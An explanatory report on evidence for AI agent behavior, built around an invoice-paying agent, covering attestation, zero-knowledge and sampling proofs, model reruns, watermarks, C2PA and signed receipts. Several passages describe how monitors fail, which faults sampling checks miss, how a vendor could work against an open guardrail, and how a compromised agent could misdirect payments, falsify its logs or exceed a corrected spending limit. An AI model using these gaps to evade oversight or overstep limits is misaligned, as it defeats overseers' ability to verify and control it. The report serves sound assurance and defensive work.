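# Per-interaction evidence and aggregate guarantees in assuring AI system behavior

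## What are the two kinds of evidence?

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". For an AI system, the claim concerns behavior, meaning the system's answers and, if it is an agent, the actions it takes through software tools. Some evidence for such a claim is about a single output or action, and much of this evidence comes from cryptography and computer security. Other evidence uses statistics to bound how often the system fails over many cases.

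Suppose an AI agent pays a company's supplier invoices, 10,000 a month. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that companies already let AI run some accounts payable work from end to end with minimal human intervention. One payment this month is for $48,000, to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also pose as suppliers and ask for this change, a scheme that Nacha (2019), which governs the American ACH transfer network, calls vendor impersonation fraud. IC3, the FBI's complaint center for internet crime, lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, the wider family of email frauds against people who make payments. An archived FBI page, *Business Email Compromise*, advises businesses to verify any change of account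 number with the person who asked for it.

The person who oversees this agent can ask whether the $48,000 payment is correct and how often the agent's payments are wrong.

Per-interaction evidence concerns a single interaction, meaning one request and the response or action that follows, such as one payment. It can be an attestation (a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, that particular code ran on a particular input and gave a particular output), a proof that a checking program accepts, or the verdict of a monitor that examined the interaction. An aggregate guarantee is a bound on how often the system fails over a stated population of cases. It comes from statistical tests or from conformal methods, which use labelled past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate.

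A good answer to one question can do little to answer the other. If 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, 100 payments a month are wrong, but the overseer still does not know whether the $48,000 payment is one of them. The recent change of bank details is a reason to suspect that it is. Similarly, a proof that this payment is right would not show whether the other 9,999 are.

### Four tools

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound function, it is impractical to find two files with the same hash. If the company stores the hash of an approved invoice and someone later changes one digit of the account number, the changed invoice's hash won't match the stored one.

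A *digital signature* is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. If the supplier signs the hash of its invoice, the company can check that the supplier's key signed exactly this invoice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a signed record proves only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the recorded action happened.

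Both tools are very good at detecting alteration. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that attaches a signed statement to an agent's responses, showing that a particular safety filter ran. They tested it by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the change every time.

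A *confidence level* describes a procedure for drawing conclusions from samples. Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of the month's payments at random and find 990 of them right. The share for the whole month could be lower, because the draw may have been lucky. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding, which *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, allows for luck by subtracting a margin:

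990/1,000 − √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.990 − 0.043 = 0.947

So at 95% confidence, at least 94.7% of the month's payments are right. Sharper formulas exist, but this one is short enough to show. If the auditors drew many samples this way, at least 95 in 100 would give a true bound. The 95% is a probability over the draw of the sample, not the chance that the $48,000 payment is right.

Cases are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution does not depend on their order, so the next case is as likely as any earlier one to hold a given rank. For example, if a company scores 99 past invoices and the next one for how unusual they look, the next one has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, provided it is exchangeable with the others and no scores tie. Exchangeable cases need not be independent, since cases that share a hidden common cause can be exchangeable and still strongly correlated.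 But an invoice from a fraudster who has studied the company and chosen when to submit it is not exchangeable with the past ones.

### Two grains of certificate

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), a work of database research, states the difference most clearly. In it, every answer or action by an agent carries obligations, such as having executed the operation correctly or stating only what the result supports. A certificate discharges an obligation and has four fields: the obligation, the kind of guarantee, the trusted components and the assumptions.

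Two kinds of guarantee apply to a single output. A certificate holds *by construction* if the system cannot express the failure. For example, an agent that can only choose payees from a fixed list cannot invent an account number. A certificate is *verified* if a deterministic check established the property. In Zhang's running example, an agent asks a database how many accounts were reachable from a given account in March. The database returns a first page of 100 rows and reports an exact total of 343. A checker can then certify the statement "343 accounts" and refute "100 accounts". It cannot certify whether any of the accounts is in Ohio, because 243 rows never arrived. It also cannot certify that the database matches the world, which is especially important when the database lists suppliers' bank details.

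*Statistical* certificates bound the rate of violations over a distribution of requests. They apply to a release policy, the rule that decides whether an output goes out, waits or goes to a person. On Zhang's account, the certificate tells us only that a certified policy let a given output through. We would know that the $48,000 payment passed through a process with a known error rate, but we would not have a probability of error for that payment itself.

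Zhang calls mixing the two kinds of evidence "a common source of overclaiming". In an invoice office, for example, a vendor whose agent gets 99% of payments right might tell the overseer that a particular payment is 99% likely to be right, without accounting for a recent change of bank details. Or the vendor might point to the signed record that comes with every payment and conclude that the agent is reliable, though the records would look just as good if a tenth of the payments went to the wrong place.

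The inherited statement may not hold when the system acts on only some of its outputs. Suppose the guarantee covers all 10,000 invoices and allows an error on at most 1%, or 100 of them. The agent pays only the 2,000 it rates as safe and sends the rest to staff. All 100 errors could fall among those 2,000 without violating the guarantee, making the error rate there 5%. Zhang states the general rule that the error rate among released outputs can be as high as the overall bound divided by the share released.

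Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) reach the same distinction from statistics in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, and they measured the effect of ignoring it. They studied a common technique in which a program asks a language model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. A sequential test can certify an answer once there is strong evidence that it makes up more than half of the model's responses to that question. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the test certified an answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 on 24% of the questions. Yet averaged over all the questions, the leading answer made up less than half of the responses. Both findings hold because the model gives mostly the same answer to some questions but varied answers to most. If each certificate were misread as a verdict on the model, that 24% would be a false-certification rate, compared with a nominal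 rate of 5%. A version of the test that gathered its evidence across questions certified nothing.

On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the model was so consistent that both readings agreed, and there the confusion would have gone unnoticed. (Consistency is also not correctness. A model can give the same wrong answer every time.)

Sampling the same question more times does not fix the confusion. The paper shows that repeated draws on one question are exchangeable but correlated when the question itself is treated as a random draw. At the 0.48 correlation measured on AIME, unlimited sampling of a single question estimates the average over all questions about as precisely as two independent draws would. Similarly, checking the $48,000 payment a thousand times is not a way to learn about the other 9,999.

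Evidence about single cases can support a claim about the population. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* makes such a claim by counting how many randomly drawn examples receive their own certificate and applying the margin shown above. Inferring from the population to a single case requires further assumptions.

### What a claim has to state

Whoever makes a claim can avoid much of this confusion by specifying it fully. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on a clearly defined property, with limits on the uncertainty, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. Combining this definition with the fields of Zhang's certificate gives five things to state: the property, the unit it applies to, what any probability ranges over, the parts one has to trust, and the assumptions. Here they are for one claim of each kind about the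 invoice agent.

| | Per-interaction claim | Aggregate claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "This payment matches the approved invoice and the supplier record." | "At most 5.3% of this month's payments were wrong, at 95% confidence." |
| Property | Amount and account number equal those on file | The company owed this sum, and it went to the party owed |
| Unit | The $48,000 payment | The month's 10,000 payments |
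| Probability ranges over | Nothing: the comparison passes or fails | The random draw of the 1,000 audited payments |
| Trusted parts | The comparison program, the machine it ran on, the supplier record | The auditors' judgments, the method of drawing the sample |
| Assumptions | The bank details on file belong to the supplier | The draw was random; for next month, that its payments are exchangeable with this month's |

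The claim about the single payment is nearly certain, but it covers only whether the payment matches the supplier record. If a fraudster got that record changed last week, the payment would still match it and the money would go to the fraudster. The aggregate claim covers the property the company cares about, but it doesn't establish whether the $48,000 payment has that property.

Statistical evidence also relies on trusted parts, which usually get less attention than they deserve. Zhang cites a test of AI-written database queries in which the certified risk was 10%, measured against labels produced by running the queries. Measured against human experts' labels, the risk was 17 to 20%. Even if the arithmetic were correct, the guarantee would apply to the wrong labels.

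### Origin, execution, compliance, correctness

The word "verified" on a payment can refer to any of four properties, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

*Origin* is who or what issued the output, and a signature establishes it. In *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed responses from commercial language models, the signature proves only that a trusted issuer bound the output to the request.

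*Execution* refers to what code ran and on what input. An attestation can establish that, but it does not by itself show that the code has any property a user would want, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about the underlying secure hardware, which will run whatever code it receives.

*Policy compliance* is whether the output obeyed a stated rule, such as a spending limit. Proof that a check ran does not prove that the output obeyed the rule. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, so they insist that nobody should advertise proof that the filter ran as proof of safety. The rule can also be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the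 agent read its limit only once, at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit.

*Correctness* is whether the output was the right one, which here means whether the company owed $48,000 and the money reached the party it owed. All the other properties can hold even when the output is wrong. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), which proposes a commercial system for settling such cases, describes an agent with valid authority that makes a valid payment to an honest merchant and still harms its user, because the agent asked for the wrong thing.

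In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap with a numerical example. A payer approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, along with one alternative recipient for each and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer then replaces the recipient of the 12-unit payout, but the payments fall due before the settlement service can verify that choice. A compromised agent can carry out a different approved plan instead. Every transfer then has an approved recipient, the exact amount and a valid signature, yet 16 of the 24 units go to the wrong recipients. Zheng and colleagues prove that no control with the same information can do better without sometimes blocking a legitimate plan. Timely, trustworthy evidence of which plan is current removes the risk. For the $48,000 payment, the equivalent is a phone call to a number the company had on file before last week.

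### Trust in one instance

This report uses the definition of trust from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021). A person trusts a system with respect to a contract, meaning some specific behavior the person expects, if they believe the system can keep the contract and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake. The system is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract, and the trust is warranted if that ability causes it. The test is whether trust would fall if the system were made worse. Signed records fail this test as a ground for believing that payments are correct, because equally valid records would keep arriving from an agent whose judgment had collapsed.

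The contract that matters most here is correctness. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, rather than on its general performance. Suppose a model is right on half of all yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance. If an explanation of its behavior shows that it does much better on some types of question than on others, a user can then trust it on specific instances, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

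Suppose that 40 of the month's 10,000 payments follow a change of bank details, and that the agent gets 20 of those wrong and 80 of the other 9,960. Its overall error rate is 1%, but the rate is 50% for the payments that follow a change of bank details and 0.8% for the rest. An overseer who knows only the overall rate has no particular reason to stop the $48,000 payment, while one who knows the pattern would hold all 40 and telephone the suppliers.

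## What does an attested response prove?

Suppose the company buys its invoice agent as a service. It sends each invoice to a vendor's server and gets back a payment instruction. The vendor promises that every instruction passes through a safety filter, but the company sees only the instruction. An attestation lets the company check that promise without access to the server. It provides evidence of execution, meaning evidence of which code ran and on what input. Several other methods provide evidence of execution without special hardware, but their overhead varies widely.

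### From code to signature

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that runs code and signs a statement of what it ran. Phones use TEEs to protect biometric logins, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Jin and colleagues describe the procedure for a program f that takes an input x and an optional secret s and returns a response r.

1. As the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement m.
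2. The program runs in the isolated area and computes r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties this response to this input.
4. The TEE puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the platform protects. A chain of certificates links that key to a company such as Intel or Amazon Web Services (AWS).
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the program's published source code, hashes the input and response, and compares both results with the document. The user also checks the signature against the platform's published key.

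The third step depends on the code being public. The TEE signs whatever value of d the program supplies, so the user needs to check in the source code that f computes d from the input and the response.

Each comparison in the last step rules out a different kind of tampering. In the tamper tests described earlier, a changed line of the filter gave the wrong measurement, a changed byte in the document broke the signature, and a changed response no longer matched d. Those tests show that the software works as designed, but they can't show that the hardware keeps its key safe. Jin and colleagues assume that AWS measures the code correctly and protects the key.

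### An attested safety filter

Proof-of-Guardrail is a system for a vendor who wants to keep an agent's design secret and still prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, was applied. The measured program is a wrapper that contains the guardrail, and the vendor's agent is loaded later as the secret s. The agent can reach a language model only through a small server inside the TEE, which applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. The user can therefore verify the wrapper and the guardrail but learns nothing about the agent.

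Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on AWS. Neither the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, nor Llama Guard 3, the model that judged whether content was safe, ran inside the TEE. The attested code sent text to these outside services and acted on the replies, so the attestation covers which services the code calls and how it calls them. The user has to decide whether to trust the services themselves. In the version the researchers demonstrated on the messaging platform Telegram, the hash also left out the input. Such a document shows that a response came through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. That would be a serious gap for an invoice agent, because the document wouldn't show which invoice was approved.

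The TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. With the content-safety filter, the slowdown was 30% in one measurement and 38% in the other, which matches the 34% average that Jin and colleagues report. With a fact-checking guardrail, it was 25% and 28%. Producing the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The choice of guardrail affects the wait much more than attestation does, because the fact checker took 16 seconds per response even without a TEE.

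The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mostly because the TEE has to hold the entire software environment in memory. For the invoice agent, it would still cost only about $138 a month, or 1.4 cents per invoice.

The weak point is the guardrail's judgment. Llama Guard 3, the filter mentioned earlier, caught only 54% of unsafe cases in a test set of user conversations. Its precision on the same set was 0.59, so about four in ten of the cases it flagged as unsafe were safe. Its precision on content it labelled safe, which matters most to someone holding an attested response, was 0.87. The remaining 13% of those cases were unsafe, and all of them could have carried a valid attestation.

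Besides these errors, Jin and colleagues give two reasons not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety. The scheme requires an open-source guardrail, which a dishonest vendor can study and work against. The TEE also doesn't measure the agent itself, so the wrapper must have no flaw that would let the agent bypass the guardrail. They suggest restricting the agent to prompts, with no executable code of its own, and accepting attestations only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice. Most users won't assess a guardrail themselves, so they would rely on that community's opinion.

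### Proving every step

A TEE moves the user's trust from the vendor to the company behind the chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the user must then trust the company's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing. A receipt signed by the vendor would not be a substitute for the TEE, because the vendor is the party under suspicion.

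Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how they work for AI models in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that define the model. A commitment is a short fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing the weights later without detection. The provider then writes the model's whole computation as equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. The proof convinces a verifier that the provider knows intermediate values that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values.

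Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a short polynomial, and the number of terms left to check halves. The verifier can accept a false total only through an unlucky choice of random numbers. The highest probability that a verifier accepts a false claim is called its soundness error, and here it is extremely small. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table that both sides fixed beforehand.

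Such a proof is quick to check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the layers with hashes, and verification takes about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model. Producing a proof takes a lot of computation, partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and there are far more of those than there are weights.

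zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would then need about 18 days of proving, since each new token requires another pass and another proof. That estimate is already out of date. Newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one, DeepProve, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. They also list a figure from the vendor Attestable: 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, on a single GPU. At that rate, a proof for a 300-token payment instruction would take about six seconds. The systems differ in hardware, numerical precision and level of security, so Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly.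 Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that proofs for large models take minutes or days.

Faster proofs would not solve a subtler problem. Song points out that full proofs usually cover an integer or fixed-point copy of the model, while the real service computes in floating point. The two can give different outputs on long texts, or when two candidate tokens are almost tied. When that happens, an honest provider cannot prove the answer it gave.

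### Checking a random part

A cheaper approach is to commit to the intermediate values and let the verifier inspect a few. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider record the activation of every neuron, meaning the number it produced for this input. The provider commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes every entry below it. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its activation and the activations that feed into it. It checks that

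activation = φ( sum of weight × incoming activation )

where φ is the model's fixed non-linear function. Then it picks one of the incoming neurons at random, repeats the check, and continues down to the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated neurons. They found that when a different model had produced the answer, the discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would tend to pass. A path from output to input must cross the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the verifier already knows.

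The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a narrower guarantee. It covers only whether the provider used a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, and it rests on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, in which the test never missed such a model. The opened values also reveal something about the model, so this is not a zero-knowledge proof. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits with many queries and for providers who would face a penalty if caught.

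The arithmetic behind all such sampling is short. Suppose that a fraction σ of the blocks of a computation is bad and that the verifier checks k blocks at random, after the provider has committed to all of them. Each check misses the bad blocks with probability 1 − σ, and all k miss with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. So the probability of finding at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Rare faults take more checks to find. If half of the blocks are bad, ten checks find at least one bad block 99.9% of the time. If 1% are bad, ten checks find one only about 10% of the time, and 105 checks about 65% of the time. For a given fraction of bad blocks, a larger model needs no more checks than a small one.

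Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, sample in two stages. The provider commits to the activations of every layer in the form of polynomials. The verifier then selects some layers and recomputes k values within each. If the verifier selects a faulty layer with probability p, and a fraction ρ of that layer's values is wrong, the chance of detection is at least

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

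apart from a negligible cryptographic term. Take a layer that the verifier selects a quarter of the time, with 10% of its values wrong. Twenty checks inside the layer would find the fault 88% of the time, but overall detection is only 22%. More checks within the layer could never raise it above 25%.

The method adds very little time. For a 13-billion-parameter model whose answer took 10.2 seconds, it added 98.6 milliseconds for the provider (0.97%) and 12 milliseconds for the verifier, who needs the model's weights but no GPU. Baser and colleagues found in their tests that it detected 96% of manipulated runs, compared with 100% for zkLLM, and they state that it does not prove the full inference correct. It also needs a one-time setup by a trusted party or group, and if that setup is compromised, the commitments no longer bind the provider.

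### A proof with a stated tolerance

FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and sets an explicit tolerance for rounding error. The provider publishes a commitment to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule (the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities). The service then runs in its normal floating-point arithmetic while software records intermediate values. After the response is complete, a separate program commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct within the tolerance. This avoids the mismatch between the proved model and the deployed one. In calibration runs on five models, the rounding limits rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks.

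A valid proof supports the claim that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the published commitment and produced this response. Under this claim, the share of faulty computation in the record is below a threshold σ, and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below a threshold ρ. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default.

Song requires the probability of accepting a response above either threshold to stay under 2⁻⁴⁰ over the whole life of the service, allowing for 2⁶⁴ random draws. Half of that probability, 2⁻⁴¹, is reserved for sampling misses. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a chance of a miss that halves with each check, so 105 checks meet the limit (2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹). Song samples three pools (the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens), which makes 315 checks in total.

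The theorem guarantees nothing about faults below the thresholds. Song notes that just under half of the computation in a pool could be faulty, or just under half of the generated tokens could break the sampling rule, in every response, without violating the guarantee. In a single draw, 105 checks would very probably hit a fault that widespread, but the theorem has to cover 2⁶⁴ draws and does not guarantee detection. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work.

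That work already takes a lot of computation. On a consumer graphics card, Song's first version took 3,878 seconds to prove a response by a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The text was 152 tokens long, including the hidden prompt and reasoning, and the model had processed it in 3.84 seconds. Verification took 12 seconds on an ordinary processor. A later version took 570 seconds in total on a stronger card. It used only 153 checks, because the random seed came from outside the provider and Song accepted a larger error, 2⁻²⁰.

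For a payment, the share of faulty tokens is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the agent generates 1,000 tokens while handling the $48,000 invoice, and five of them spell the account number. If only those five were wrong, they would make up 0.5% of the tokens, far below a 50% or 10% threshold. By the formula, 105 random checks would include at least one of them 41% of the time. Song says FlashProve-Next is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. A full proof takes more work, but it leaves no such gap because it covers every step.

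### Running the model again

The most direct check is to repeat the computation, but the same model often gives different text on the same input. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and the order depends on the hardware and on what else the server is doing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose its top-ranked token.

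Token-DiFR removes the other source of variation, the random choice of tokens. Models commonly choose a token by adding random noise to the score of every possible token and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the noise is identical, and only rounding can make their choices differ. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the text again. For each token, it computes how far the total for the provider's choice falls below the total for its own. The gap is zero when they agree, which happens for over 98% of tokens when the provider is honest. The verifier averages the gaps and compares the result with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

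Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider. It distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than most single answers contain. Karvonen and colleagues note that at larger sample sizes the method verifies a batch as a whole rather than each response in it. So for subtle faults it provides something closer to aggregate evidence, even though it starts from individual responses. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead of tokens and needs as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

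Someone also has to decide which differences count as legitimate. For one model, a standard software library produced differences about as large as those from a deliberate reduction in precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline and say the choice is ultimately up to the user.

Both methods need the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot use them. A company could use them to check a vendor that runs an open model, and a developer could use them to check its own servers. The table compares the methods on this and other points.

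| Method | What the verifier needs | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation (Jin and colleagues) | Source code of the wrapper, input, response, platform's public key | The chip or cloud company, and any outside services the code calls | 25–38% slower; 5 ms to verify |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (systems in Xia and colleagues) | Commitment to the weights, input, response, proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the translation of the model into equations | From 803 s per pass (13 billion parameters) to 0.02 s per token (31 billion) |
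| TensorCommitments (Baser and colleagues) | Weights and public parameters, but no GPU | The one-time setup and the coverage of the sampling | 0.97% for the provider; 12 ms to verify |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Commitment to the model, request, response, proof | Cryptographic assumptions; faults below the thresholds may pass | 570–3,878 s for a short response (0.6 billion parameters); 11–12 s to verify |
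| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, prompt, random seed, hardware to run the model | The verifier's own copy of the model and its threshold | Nothing for the provider; one pass for the verifier |

Most companies would rent a closed model, so they would not have the weights that the less computationally expensive methods in the table require. They would have to either trust a chip company or use a proof, which takes more computation.

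### The $48,000 payment

Suppose again that a fraudster got the supplier record changed last week, this time by emailing a clerk. The agent reads the invoice and the record, finds nothing wrong, and issues the instruction to pay $48,000. The measurement matches the published code, and the hash matches the input and the response. A full zero-knowledge proof would also be valid, because the model did compute this instruction from this record. If the company reran the model, it would use the same record and get the same account number.

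None of these methods checks whether its input is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return, which includes the result of a lookup in the supplier record. Szyller (2026) describes this problem in TEEs as "garbage in, attested garbage out" in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning.

The attestation would still help after the company discovered the loss. If the hashed input included the supplier record, the company could establish which account number the agent received and rule out that someone altered the instruction after the agent sent it. Investigators could then focus on the record and the clerk's email.

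The company could also ask for attestation of a better program. The wrapper might hold every payment to a recently changed account until an employee enters the result of a phone call to the supplier. An attestation would then prove that this rule ran on the $48,000 payment, but not that anyone had called the supplier.

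## What do provenance marks and signed action records prove?

An attested response is evidence about a computation. Signatures can also cover the documents the invoice agent reads, which other people made, and the instructions it sends, which other companies carry out. A provenance mark is signed metadata or a watermark that shows where content came from. A receipt is a signed record that an action took place.

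### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for signed metadata. Under its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera or program marks a file in four steps.

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool created it.
2. It computes a hash of all or part of the file, which ties the assertions to this content.
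3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs the claim with the signer's key.
4. It bundles everything into a manifest, which it can embed in the file.

Software that edits the file later can add a manifest of its own and keep the old ones, so the file accumulates a history.

The signature identifies whoever holds the signing certificate, who may not be the person who made the content. C2PA keeps a Trust List of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software signers. According to C2PA (2025), any organization that runs a certificate authority and meets the published requirements can join the list. A valid manifest from a signer certified by a listed authority establishes that the signer made these assertions about this content and that nobody has changed either since. The assertions could still be false, and C2PA states in its explainer that credentials do not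 show whether assertions are true.

Anyone can also remove the manifest, and C2PA offers no protection against complete removal. The signature, hash and editing history are lost with it, and the file looks like one that never had a manifest. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything. C2PA's partial remedy is to store a copy of the manifest in a repository, where it can be found using a watermark in the content or a fingerprint of the content.

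Suppose the $48,000 invoice arrives as a PDF with a valid manifest from a well-known accounting program. The company could then tell that no one had changed the account number after the program signed the file. But a fraudster with a subscription to the same program could produce an equally valid manifest.

### A score for one text

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of metadata. In a design for text that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each token, and the model slightly favors green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and computes

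z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The score measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give. Text of 200 tokens without a watermark has about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector that flags scores of 4 or more would therefore flag a text of this length only if it had at least 129 green tokens. Unmarked text would reach that about 3 times in 100,000 if each token were an independent coin toss. Tokens in repetitive text are not independent, so developers also have to measure the false positive rate on real documents.

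The detector computes its score from one text, but interpreting that score requires knowing the detector's error rates over many texts. Suppose a company runs the detector on a million human-written emails and 30 watermarked ones. It would falsely flag about 30 of the million, so even if it caught all 30 watermarked emails, about half of its flags would be wrong. The false positive rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how likely it is that a flagged email came from the model.

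Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer texts. If the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 60%, a typical 200-token text scores 2.8, which is too low for the detector to flag, while a typical 2,000-token text scores 8.9. Each replaced word weakens the signal a little, whereas changing a single byte of signed content makes verification fail.

### What European providers have to do

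Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted in July gave providers until December 2 to comply for systems already on the market before August 2, but that extension has now ended.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. As of November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

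The drafters concluded that in most cases no single technique meets the law's requirements. Signatories therefore apply at least digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video and text in containers such as PDFs. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says only C2PA meets the metadata criteria. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Signatories can also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs, but these do not replace the required marks.

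Signatories must also provide a detection tool, mostly free of charge, that lets users download its results in signed form. They test it against ordinary changes such as compression, paraphrasing and printing followed by scanning. They must also consider deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto other content. The Code requires low error rates on varied samples but sets no maximum. Until recognized benchmarks exist, signatories can use their own, so two providers' false positive rates may not be comparable.

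The most suspicious document in the invoice agent's case may be the email that asked to change the bank details. Signatories may limit watermark detection in plain text to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, so a clerk might be unable to check the email for a watermark. A positive result would not help much anyway, because honest suppliers also use AI to write emails.

### Who signs the record of an action?

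When the agent pays an invoice, the vendor that operates the agent and the bank that receives the instruction can each sign a record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that the receiving service, here the bank, should sign, because a compromised agent can omit or invent entries in its own log and a dishonest operator can rewrite them.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request or refuses it, then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and posts it to a public log that independent witnesses also sign. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, verifies them and decrypts them.

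The cryptography is fast. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach a public log.

Which errors the company can discover depends on who signs the record. The table assumes that the bank issues a receipt for every instruction and that the company can retrieve every receipt.

| What goes wrong | With only the operator's signed record | With only the bank's signed receipts |
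|---|---|---|
| The operator leaves out a payment it sent | The company sees nothing missing | A receipt reveals the payment |
| The operator reports a payment it never sent | The entry looks genuine | No receipt supports the report |
| The operator changes an old entry | It can sign the new version | The receipt still has the original hashes |
| The agent drops a valid invoice before contacting the bank | An honest operator's record can show it | The bank has nothing to sign |
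| The bank signs a false receipt | The operator's entry may contradict the bank's claim | The receipt looks genuine |

Having both records is better than having only one, because a mismatch between them is a warning. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes that both parties sign each record and that hashes link the records into a chain. Zhou also points out that agents can acquire new tools while their old credentials remain valid. In Zhou's scheme, an agent's certificate contains a hash of its tool list, and the agent loses access if the list changes.

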